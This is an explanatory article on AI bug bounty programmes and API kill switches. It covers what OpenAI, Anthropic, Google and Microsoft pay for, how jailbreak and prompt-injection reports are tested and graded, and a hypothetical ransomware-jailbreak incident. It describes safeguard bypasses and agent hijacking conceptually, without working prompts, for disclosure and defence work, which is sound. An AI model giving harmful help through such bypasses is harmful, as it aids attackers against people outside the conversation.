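# Bug bounty programmes and API kill switches for misuse of AI systems

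## What are AI bug bounties and API kill switches?

An AI bug bounty is a programme in which an AI developer pays outsiders for valid reports of specified kinds of flaws in its system. An API kill switch is a control, prepared in advance, that lets the developer quickly disable a model or one of its functions without releasing new software. Before AI developers adopted them, software companies used bounties to find security holes and kill switches to turn off features that were causing problems. AI developers now also use both against misuse, which means a person using an AI system to cause harm, such as by writing ransomware, rather than the system malfunctioning by itself.

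### Hosted models and the API

Claude and ChatGPT run on hosted models, which means that the models' parameters, the numbers set during training, stay on computers that the developer owns or rents. People use a hosted model through a website or an app. Other companies' software uses it through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to the model and returns its answers. For example, a bank's help page might send a customer's question to the model over the API and show the answer under the bank's logo.

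Long after a model's release, its developer can still refuse a request, slow an account down, pass the work to a weaker model or stop serving the model altogether, because every request runs on machines the developer controls. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) argues that developers should prepare to take these steps, because testing before release will miss some dangers. In one of its hypothetical incidents, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour. The model itself is unchanged, but autonomous agents that used to stall at the old limit become practical, and somebody uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services.

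A developer that hosts its model has less control over who uses it than over the requests it receives. The developer knows its paying customers, but O'Brien and his co-authors point out that it may find the users of those customers' products much harder to identify. It loses control over both users and requests if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download the parameters and run them. The developer can take down the download page, but copies already downloaded will still work.

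### The basic terms

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. One example is training the model to refuse. Another is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and can block them. For instance, a classifier can stop a request for ransomware before the main model replies.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that it produces, say, working malware when it should have refused. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so the technique that produced the malware would also produce help with a chemical weapon. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes this as the most concerning kind. Anthropic needed a working test for universal jailbreaks in order to pay bounties,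 so its earlier *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* defines a jailbreak as universal if it gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

A bug bounty pays people for reporting flaws. When OpenAI opened its first bounty, it offered between $200 and $20,000 for each security hole. A disclosure programme is a published channel with rules for reporting flaws, but without payment. Anthropic, for example, asks people to email it about safety problems in its current models, with enough detail for staff to reproduce them. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and 36% had no public channel for reports. The rest gave little more than a contact address.

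A kill switch disables a function quickly, without a new release of the software. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, used the term for the few long-lived controls that let operators turn off a non-vital function when a system is under strain. His example is a shop that drops the recommendations panel from its home page during a rush. Operators must be able to do this at once, so the control has to exist before the emergency. Digital Trends (2023) reported that in July 2023 OpenAI turned off one function of ChatGPT, web browsing, because a user who asked for the full text of a page might get it against the wishes of the page's owner. A fallback, such as a weaker model, is what users get in place of a disabled function.

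### From a report to restored service

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates the handling of software flaws. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. A report of AI misuse goes through much the same stages, with one addition. In a hypothetical case, a developer hosts a model that can write and run code, and a researcher finds a way to prompt it into producing working ransomware, but only while the code-running function is on.

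The researcher tries the technique twenty times, and it works twelve times. This shows that the flaw exists, so she stops testing and does not use the ransomware.

She sends a report to the developer through its bug bounty programme. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts on flaw reporting. The developers among them wanted reports to give the model's name and version, the access channel, and the reporter's location (because laws differ). The same model may be available through a website, an API and another company's product, and staff who test the wrong one may find nothing. Most of the twelve reporting systems the team surveyed asked only for the model's name or left the other details to free text.

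*Triage.* Staff sort incoming reports by validity, severity and owner. They repeat the researcher's attempts, succeed at a similar rate, and pass the case to the team responsible for cyber misuse. The researcher is now eligible for the bounty. Staff also find three accounts in their logs that have already used the technique, so they decide not to wait for a fix.

*Containment.* In this added step, the developer suspends the three accounts and uses a kill switch to turn off the model's ability to run code for everybody. As a fallback, the model still answers questions and writes code as text. Customers whose products rely on running code get a notice explaining the change.

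To repair the flaw, engineers collect variants of the technique and retrain a classifier to recognise them. They then also test it on harmless programming requests, because a classifier that blocked all code would stop the ransomware but make the product useless for legitimate programming. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), guidance for software suppliers from the US cybersecurity agency and four partner agencies, recommends asking the researcher to check the fix and looking for other flaws of the same class.

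To restore service, the developer first turns code execution back on for 1% of users, watches what the classifier blocks and lets through, and then turns it on for the rest. It also publishes an account of the flaw that leaves out the technique for exploiting it.

A bug bounty encourages researchers to find and report flaws, and it may bring them back to test the repair. An API kill switch is used to contain an incident and later to restore service. Both tools still need staff to triage reports and repair flaws. Otherwise, bounty reports pile up and a function that has been switched off stays off permanently. The warning that prompts a shutdown doesn't have to come from a bounty. In a hypothetical incident described by O'Brien and his co-authors, it came from journalists.

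Containment suits hosted AI models better than ordinary software. When a program runs on customers' own computers, its vendor can write a patch, but the party that installs it, which CERT/CC calls the deployer, is often someone else. The developer of a hosted model is usually both vendor and deployer, so its changes reach every user whether or not they want them.

### How a misuse flaw differs from a software bug

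Programmers expect a reported bug to recur when the same input is repeated, but a language model's answers vary, and a technique that works in the morning may fail that afternoon with no change to the model. Bounties therefore need rules about how often a failure must occur. For prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page, file or message to make an AI agent follow the attacker's instructions, OpenAI (2026) accepts only behaviour that occurs at least half the time. Such a threshold saves triage staff from investigating flukes, but flaws below it can still be harmful. If a jailbreak works once in ten tries, and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in seven tries is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Watching for repeated attempts is therefore useful even when a developer cannot block an individual attempt.

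Repairs are also less certain for a model. In a conventional program, an engineer can often find the faulty line, change it and confirm that the failure has gone. A model's behaviour arises from all its parameters together, so there is no single line to change. The developer can retrain the model or its classifiers to make a technique succeed less often, but this does not guarantee that a reworded version will fail. In 2023 OpenAI excluded such problems from its bounty because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to the rules quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, and that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. When it repaired Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its new classifier blocked the reported technique in over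 99% of cases but also stopped more innocent coding requests than before.

Hardly anyone wants a program to keep its security hole, but many people want a model that can search code for weaknesses. The code's owner needs to find them before an intruder does, and the two may ask in identical words. Anthropic therefore sorts cyber requests into four classes, from prohibited uses such as building ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The hard cases in between include the routine work of security professionals, who write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and break into systems with the owner's permission. This work is legitimate because of who they are and who authorised them, which the text of a request does not reliably show. Anthropic blocks such work in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be acting properly, so some defenders lose a useful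 tool.

Finally, severity depends on what an attacker could do without the jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If the same jailbreak led a model to the flaw today, an attacker would gain nothing, because every security scanner detects it, and Anthropic's draft scale would give the finding its lowest grade. A developer therefore cannot grade a jailbreak by examining its own model alone. It also has to know what rival models and ordinary tools can do on the day of the report.

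Some people don't accept that AI flaws need separate treatment. Ordinary software is never wholly secure either. Piao and colleagues describe the view that the result of a failure matters more than its mechanism. On this view, if private data leaks, the company should pay for the report and fix the hole, whether the cause was a badly written database query or a planted instruction to a chatbot. They add that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting abusive letters, so what is new about AI may be that the public expects the product to prevent harm.

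The collected policies suggest that both sides are right about different flaws. Where companies described an AI flaw by the security rule it breaks, such as access to another customer's data, they accepted it 91% of the time. Of the eleven companies that mentioned jailbreaking, three accepted it. Eleven is a small number, but the companies' reasons match the differences above. Five excluded some AI flaws because reports could not be reproduced consistently, and Google wrote that fully mitigating jailbreaks might be infeasible. Traditional bug bounties handle data leaks well enough, but they are a poor fit for cases where an AI system gives harmful help to the person who asked for it.

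### A short history

Tripadvisor's disclosure policy from December 2018 is the earliest in Piao and colleagues' collection to mention AI, which it excluded. OpenAI (2023) opened its security bounty on 11 April 2023 through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes for others. Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* that within a day more than 500 people had signed up and the programme had recorded 14 flaws. OpenAI had asked for familiar kinds of security flaws, in areas including logins, payments and interfaces. Jailbreaks came first in its list of excluded safety issues, which BetaNews reproduced in *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security*, and OpenAI directed people who found one to an unpaid form.

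In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic invited selected researchers to attack a new set of safeguards before release. It worked with HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Limiting the bounty to universal jailbreaks meant Anthropic didn't have to pay for each of the many narrow ones, and testing before release let it fix flaws before customers depended on the safeguards.

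On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for abuse and safety risks. It covers problems that could lead to real harm but are not conventional security vulnerabilities, such as the hijacking of a user's AI agent. General jailbreaks remained out of scope, although OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on specific dangers, including biological ones. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced another HackerOne programme, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The next day it restored public access to the model, which had been withdrawn for 19 days because of a jailbreak report.

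## What do AI bug bounties pay for, and who may take part?

AI bug bounties mostly pay for flaws that let an attacker harm someone else through an AI product, for instance by hijacking a user's agent or reading another customer's data. They seldom pay for jailbreaks. The main exception is a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic offer tens of thousands of dollars for one, but only to researchers they accepted beforehand.

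### The main programmes in late 2026

OpenAI runs its public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its older bounty for security holes, and staff may move a report from one to the other. The safety programme covers attacks that hijack a user's agent, and cases where one of OpenAI's agents does something forbidden on OpenAI's website at scale. OpenAI also pays for model outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and for ways around account controls, such as evading a ban or the checks that keep out automated users. Bans are a common way to contain misuse, but they achieve little if the banned user can return immediately.

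OpenAI's programme does not pay for ordinary jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information that a search engine would easily find. However, it may pay for an unlisted flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete remedy.

OpenAI runs a separate, private bounty programme for biological jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and offered $25,000 to the first person whose prompt got the model to answer them all from a clean chat without setting off moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and doubled the reward to $50,000. Since 27 July, only jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 have qualified, with later models to follow. Applicants give their name,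 affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in several high-risk fields. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now pays up to $35,000, but the jailbreak must reveal detailed harmful information about biological threats. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers, for authorised testing only. The programme also aims to give people a legitimate way to report jailbreaks already circulating in public.

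Anthropic opened a disclosure programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that the programme pays nothing and that anyone can submit without an NDA. Anthropic is most concerned about jailbreaks that unlock work such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply, or that let the model find security holes that other widely available models cannot. It does not treat techniques for revealing Claude's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as a cyber risk. Its cyber classifiers also do not cover cheating in games or scams that involve no malware.

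In October 2025, Google moved AI reports from its product abuse programme to a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top base reward is $20,000, and jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues are out of scope, though Google still encourages people to report them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that the overall maximum is $30,000 and that the highest rewards go to flaws in flagship products such as Search, the Gemini apps and Gmail.

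Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000 for flaws in Copilot, its AI assistant. The top reward is for critical code-injection flaws, a long-familiar kind of security hole. Reports of "inference manipulation", which concerns the running of the model itself, can earn at most $8,000. Microsoft excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker, as it does in its bounty for the office version of Copilot. Researchers can report harmful content through the same portal, under the label "AI derived harm", but it does not normally earn a bounty. Microsoft asks them to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI.

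| Programme | What it covers | Main exclusions | Maximum reward | Platform and entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Bug Bounty | Agent hijacking, proprietary information, account integrity | General jailbreaks | Not given in the launch announcement | Public; researchers apply through OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Other harms; GPT-5.5 and earlier | $50,000 | Private platform; application and NDA |
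| Anthropic: model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks; ordinary security holes | $35,000 | HackerOne; application and NDA |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Jailbreaks in other fields | Unpaid | HackerOne; open to anyone, no NDA |
| Google: AI programme | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | Jailbreaks, prompt injections, alignment issues | $30,000 | Google's Bug Hunters site; public |
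| Microsoft: Copilot | Security flaws that affect customers | Harmful content; prompt injections that affect only the attacker | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Microsoft's researcher portal; public, using a personal account |

Suppose a researcher found a jailbreak that produces working ransomware and reported it to each of these companies. Anthropic would accept the report if the model were Fable 5, but would pay nothing. Google would call it out of scope, and Microsoft would probably class it as a content issue. OpenAI might pay under its case-by-case exception if it saw a discrete remedy. Neither of the biological programmes would apply. Researchers who want to be paid for finding misuse therefore have more reason to work on hijacked agents or biology than on ransomware.

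The largest rewards are for conventional security. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that exceptional critical findings could now earn $172,000, more than three times the top biological reward. OpenAI mentioned the larger bounties in a post about testing its own defences, which suggests that the increase was meant for security holes. For comparison, Google pays up to $250,000 for a full chain of flaws that breaks into its Chrome browser, according to SecurityWeek.

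Third parties pay for some of what the developers leave out. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a contest in which people attack leading companies' models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, put the prize money at $300,000 in October.

### How 264 vendors treat AI flaws

These large programmes are atypical of the industry. Piao and colleagues took their 264 companies from product lists published by the market research firm Gartner and tracked policy changes until August 2025, so their survey predates both OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Google's separate AI programme.

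Of the companies studied, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reports, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that make models, 48% mentioned AI flaws or products, and only 8% had no channel. Among vendors of data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel. The researchers suggest that attackers may find such platforms harder to reach than a chatbot on the open internet.

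The figures on scope are based on much smaller numbers. The researchers found 140 mentions of AI flaws in the policies and checked whether the company had declared each flaw in scope. One company can account for several mentions.

| How the policy describes the flaw | Mentions | In scope | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the security goal it violates, such as control over access to data | 32 | 29 | 91% |
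| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The three companies that accept jailbreaks make up about 1% of the full sample. Another 253 did not mention jailbreaking, so outsiders cannot tell how they would handle a report. Across the table, vendors readily accept reports of flaws that expose customers' data or the vendors' own intellectual property, but they differ on whether to accept reports about what the model says to its user.

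Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles and called 46 of them (17%) proactive. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain with examples what they want. Another 29, including Apple and Nvidia, just add AI products or flaws to an existing list. The remaining eight, which then included OpenAI, offer a separate unpaid channel, such as an email address for model problems.

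The 115 companies (44%) in the largest profile take security reports but have not updated their policies to cover AI. Of these, 49 have their policy on a bounty platform whose submission form lists AI flaws as an option, but they have never said whether they want such reports. A company without AI rules may still accept reports of AI flaws. The maker of Cursor, a programming tool, has no AI rules in its policy, yet it patched a flaw that let a planted prompt run code on a user's machine.

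The third profile, restrictive, covers 103 companies (39%). The label is a little misleading, because 96 of them are the companies with no channel for any kind of flaw. Only seven had a policy and used it to turn AI reports away, and one of those, the bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary. (The 46 proactive companies and these seven make 53, which is five more than the 48 said to mention AI, so the boundaries between profiles are approximate.)

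Most companies that pay for AI flaws use their usual rates. Of the 33 bounties the survey found with public reward information for AI flaws, 20 made no distinction between AI and other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. No bounty offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious traditional flaw.

### Why most vendors exclude jailbreaks

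Brown and Jaycox (2024) give Google's reasons for not paying for jailbreaks in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it, so staff struggle to identify who was harmed. Google also pays only the first person to report a bug, so it must be able to tell whether two reports describe the same one. This is hard with jailbreaks because two prompts with almost no words in common can exploit the same weakness. Finally, any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so Google could end up paying for them indefinitely.

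Many jailbreaks also do little harm. Google (2023) ruled out reports of an AI product doing something harmful that other tools could already do, such as finding a hole in open-source software that a public scanner would also find. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, eight vendors excluded AI flaws for lack of demonstrable impact, the most common reason. Seven said the supposed attack was expected behaviour, and two said they could not patch the flaw.

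Google applies the argument about patching to abuse more generally. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes security holes, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". For example, a feature that drafts persuasive emails for a charity will also draft them for a scammer. Google usually keeps such features running and adds protections against large-scale exploitation. But Google pays for reports of some abuse risks, so the lack of a clean fix cannot be its only reason for excluding jailbreaks.

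The volume of reports has become a more pressing concern since Google gave these reasons. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that AI tools had produced a surge of vulnerability reports, and that the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme for widely used software, had stopped taking new reports. A bounty that paid for any jailbreak would be an obvious target for mass submissions, because a language model can keep generating variants of a prompt.

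Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that blanket exclusion loses the reports that matter most. Both would gain from better channels, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak in a model from xAI, now SpaceXAI. The company excludes model problems from its bounty and directs reports of them to an email address. He sent redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say he received only an automated reply. They also tried the feedback buttons in Google's products and found no way to describe a technique rather than a single bad answer.

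They also dispute the claim about fixes. They write that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 partly supports them, though it also blocked more harmless requests.

They overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to take a jailbreak on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anyone can submit a universal jailbreak on biological threats through Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, and Anthropic gives an email address for other jailbreaks in the rules of its security bounty. Neither route offers payment. The complaint is fairer as a criticism of companies that provide only a feedback button or an unanswered mailbox.

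Nobody has measured how many serious reports the exclusions prevent, and the argument that they prevent many rests mainly on experiences like Barton-Cooper's. Most of the vendors' reasons are objections to paying for every jailbreak, and they are much weaker against a bounty limited to universal jailbreaks in one dangerous field. Such a bounty defines harm in advance with a fixed set of questions, and few people can win because a single technique must get the model to answer all of them. A biological attack would also harm people outside the attacker's own session. Duplicate reports and the lack of a permanent fix remain problems, but OpenAI and Anthropic evidently consider both tolerable.

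Google has been more cautious. Brown and Jaycox accept that jailbreaks do real harm and say that researchers have consistently asked Google to include them. The pair planned to give chosen researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to judge their impact and recognise duplicates. Ten months later, Google's new AI programme still excluded jailbreaks.

### Public or invited?

A developer that decides to pay for jailbreaks must also decide who may take part. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute published advice on such programmes on 2 September 2025, in the institute's *From bugs to bypasses*. They call a jailbreak a "safeguard bypass", and they distinguish bypass bounty programmes from bypass disclosure programmes. They started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for reports of software flaws.

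The two bodies' first condition, as summarised in Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, is that a developer needs mature security management and an established disclosure process before it invites reports of bypasses, because otherwise it might mishandle them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* also reports their warning that sorting and managing the reports could take considerable effort. They expect outside reports to help keep safeguards effective after a model's release, and a programme to give researchers practice and draw more of the security community into the work.

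Both warnings are reasons to start small. A public programme brings in more people with more varied ideas, but a company without enough staff to review their reports ends up with working jailbreaks that it has not fixed. By inviting a few dozen people, it can keep the number of reports close to what its staff can handle, and add participants as the staff get faster.

The materials used in biological testing are also sensitive. Anthropic shares a set of harmful questions with the people it accepts, and a successful participant obtains detailed answers to them. Publishing the questions would give malicious users ideas about what to ask. It would also let people tailor a prompt to those questions alone, so the questions would no longer test whether a prompt works universally. Testing whether an agent can be hijacked does not require such secrecy, because a researcher can plant an instruction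 on her own web page and send her own agent to read it. This may be why OpenAI opened its agent bounty to the public and kept the biological one private.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer another explanation for the difference between Anthropic's two jailbreak programmes. They think Anthropic opened the cyber programme to everyone because it was under pressure from the US government's intervention over Fable 5, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. The timing fits, since Anthropic launched the programme around the time it restored public access. Both explanations could be true, but neither explains the lack of pay.

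Selective programmes can also miss skilled people. Developers tend to choose people with a track record, and some of the best jailbreakers may have none they can put on a form. Others qualify but refuse the confidentiality terms. Anthropic has loosened its selection over time. It began with invitations only and later used a second HackerOne programme to test classifiers it had not yet released. Now anyone may apply to its model safety bounty at any time, though the company still chooses whom to admit.

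Public programmes also have entry rules. Anthropic's security bounty excludes people on sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions. Participants must register with a HackerOne email alias so that staff can match test traffic to a person. To limit the number of reports, Anthropic requires a working demonstration with each one, and it may close unproven reports from scanners or AI systems.

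## How is a report tested, graded and paid?

Before a developer pays for a report, its staff repeat the attack, check whether somebody has already reported the same weakness, and judge how much harm the results could do. Repeating the attack takes some statistics because a language model's answers vary. Judging the harm causes more argument because OpenAI and Anthropic grade the jailbreaks they pay for against rubrics that outsiders cannot see. In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, which it proposes to use to decide how fast to respond. The grade does not affect payment, since Anthropic's cyber programme is unpaid.

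### Test access and routing

A researcher who joins Anthropic's biological programme receives a free model alias, which she uses in her API requests in place of the ordinary model's name. The alias marks her traffic as a test. An ordinary customer who spent a week asking Claude about dangerous pathogens would risk losing her account, and staff would have to work out whether she meant harm. The alias also helps Anthropic find out how well its monitoring detects attacks, which is one of the programme's stated aims. Staff know that requests sent through the alias include attacks, so they can count how many the monitoring missed.

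The alias follows the live system, so the target can change while the researcher is working. If Anthropic updates a classifier on Wednesday, a technique that worked on Monday may fail when staff first try it on Thursday. A careful researcher records the time of each attempt and the model's full answers so that staff can tell a repaired flaw from a false claim.

She uses the alias to work through the list of harmful biological questions that Anthropic gives participants. Her technique has to get past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains from written rules about what to allow and block. If she finds an ordinary security hole, such as a misconfigured server, she has to report it through a different form.

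OpenAI's safety bounty and security bounty teams share triage. They may move a report from one programme to the other, depending on which programme covers the flaw and which team owns the problem. Researchers outside the company can find it hard to tell which programme applies. Evading a ban counts as a safety problem, while reaching features or data beyond an account's permissions counts as a security problem. Suppose a researcher finds that altering one field in a request lets a banned user return and also opens a paid feature. If the teams couldn't transfer reports, both might reject hers, each assuming that it belonged to the other.

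### How often an attack has to work

OpenAI requires an agent hijack to work at least half the time, but its announcement doesn't give the number of trials. In a short test, an attack that usually fails can pass by chance.

If an attack's true success rate is p and staff run n independent trials, the chance of exactly i successes is C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials succeed. The chance that the attack passes is the sum of these chances for every i from half of n to n. In a test of ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 30% has a 10.3% chance of exactly five successes, 3.7% of six, 0.9% of seven, and 0.2% of eight or more. It therefore passes about 15% of the time, although its true success rate is well below the required 50%.

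| True success rate | Chance of at least 5 in 10 | Chance of at least 10 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 40% | 37% | 24% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% |
| 60% | 83% | 87% |
| 70% | 95% | 98% |

Going from ten trials to twenty removes two-thirds of the false passes for attacks that work 30% of the time, and it slightly helps attacks that are well above the 50% threshold. It does little for borderline cases. An attack that works exactly half the time meets the rule but fails the test about four times in ten, with either ten or twenty trials. With 100 trials, a 60% attack would pass about 98% of the time and a 30% attack almost never would. But an agent may take several minutes to finish a task, and somebody has to check what it did, so running 100 trials of every report would be expensive.

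These figures assume that staff fix the number of trials beforehand. If a tester can stop whenever the results look good, an attack that works 30% of the time will show a success rate of at least half at some point in 60% of tests, often because the first attempt succeeded. A researcher can fool herself in a similar way by running five batches of ten and submitting the best one. Each batch has about a 15% chance of reaching half, so the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. Staff therefore need to run their own trials and exclude the researcher's from the count.

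Staff also need to avoid assuming that a researcher exaggerated when their own tests succeed less often. In the hypothetical ransomware case, the researcher's technique worked twelve times in twenty, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. If staff then got seven successes in twenty, both results could easily come from a single technique that works about half the time.

Running more trials does not help if the conditions differ between them. An agent might always follow a planted instruction when it reads a page in one browser, and never in another. Staff who split their trials evenly between the two would record 50% and conclude that the attack was erratic, when it works every time against anyone using the first browser. This is a good reason for a report to give the exact product and settings, and for staff to test those first.

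OpenAI's 50% rule measures how easily staff can confirm a hijack, and it is a poor guide to harm. If an attacker plants text on a web page that 1,000 agents read, and the attack works 30% of the time, it hijacks about 300 of them, but the rule would still exclude it. A developer could pay only for reports that meet such a rule and still log those that fall below it, since an attack that works 30% of the time may work more than 50% of the time after the next change to the model.

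### Duplicates and the size of the reward

Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks only if they are novel, but its programme rules include no test for novelty. With ordinary software, staff can treat two reports as duplicates if one repair fixes both. They could test jailbreaks in a similar way by retraining a classifier on the first technique and then running the second against it. If the second technique now fails, the two probably exploit the same weakness. But a classifier that has become stricter overall would block both even if they exploited different weaknesses, and the second researcher would lose a reward she had earned.

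The novelty condition also fits poorly with the programme's aim of encouraging reports of jailbreaks that are already public. A jailbreak copied from a forum is hardly novel in the usual sense, though it may be new to Anthropic. The rules don't make clear whether someone who reports one would be paid.

Once staff have accepted a jailbreak, they set the reward on a sliding scale up to $35,000, based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Accuracy matters because a jailbroken model can give a confident answer that is wrong, and an attacker who followed it would fail. If two researchers each got answers to every question on the list, but the first got textbook generalities and the second got correct laboratory detail, a simple pass mark would pay them equally, although only the second set of answers would help an attacker. OpenAI's biological bounty relies more on a pass mark,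 since its main reward requires answers to all five questions.

The sliding scale is fairer to partial successes, but someone with expertise in biology has to read the answers, and two experts may disagree. Anthropic uses an internal rubric and keeps sole discretion over the decision. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to this arrangement at both companies because they think developers have a reason to grade low. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a successful universal jailbreak undermines that claim. They write that companies contest severity and set the timetable for repairs unilaterally, even when the findings come from an established tester such as FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation. They also cite users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who complained that participants in OpenAI's biological bounty for GPT-5.5 have no recourse if OpenAI rejects a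 submission.

They propose a published rubric, detailed enough for an expert in the field to judge whether a submission meets it, and ideally an appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the independent expert only with its leadership's approval. It would also have to include the decision in published statistics, so a company that habitually graded low would become known for it.

A detailed rubric for biology could be dangerous if it showed which steps of making a weapon are hardest to get right. The developer could publish the general criteria and keep the questions and model answers secret. An appeal is harder to arrange, because the independent expert would have to see the dangerous answers. A few vetted experts could review them under confidentiality terms, much like those bounty participants already accept. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have shown that companies have a motive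 to give reports low grades. It is unknown whether companies act on it, because nobody outside them has been able to compare a set of grades with the reports behind them.

### Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) is the most detailed attempt so far at a public rubric. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted organisations access to its strongest cyber models. The scale is meant partly to give developers and governments shared terms for discussing a jailbreak. They lacked such terms in June, when a report led to the withdrawal of Fable 5.

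Staff score a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker would get from it, and ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how soon it could cause harm.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output is at expert level, or speeds up experts significantly |
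| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability, which scores 0 | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

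Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse because both concern skill. Capability gain is about skill in hacking, and depends mainly on whether the output would help someone who already has that skill. Ease of weaponisation is about skill in using language models. A jailbreak might take an expert prompter a week to get working and then produce attacks that no human expert could match. It would rate high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

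The quality of the output also affects capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed security holes and three are real, the attacker has to know enough to pick out the three. That is the hardest part of the work, so the score is lower.

Staff add up the four scores and convert the total into one of five bands: CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples for the highest and lowest bands. A publicly shared prompt that disables the model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a well-known way of attacking databases, is CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials.

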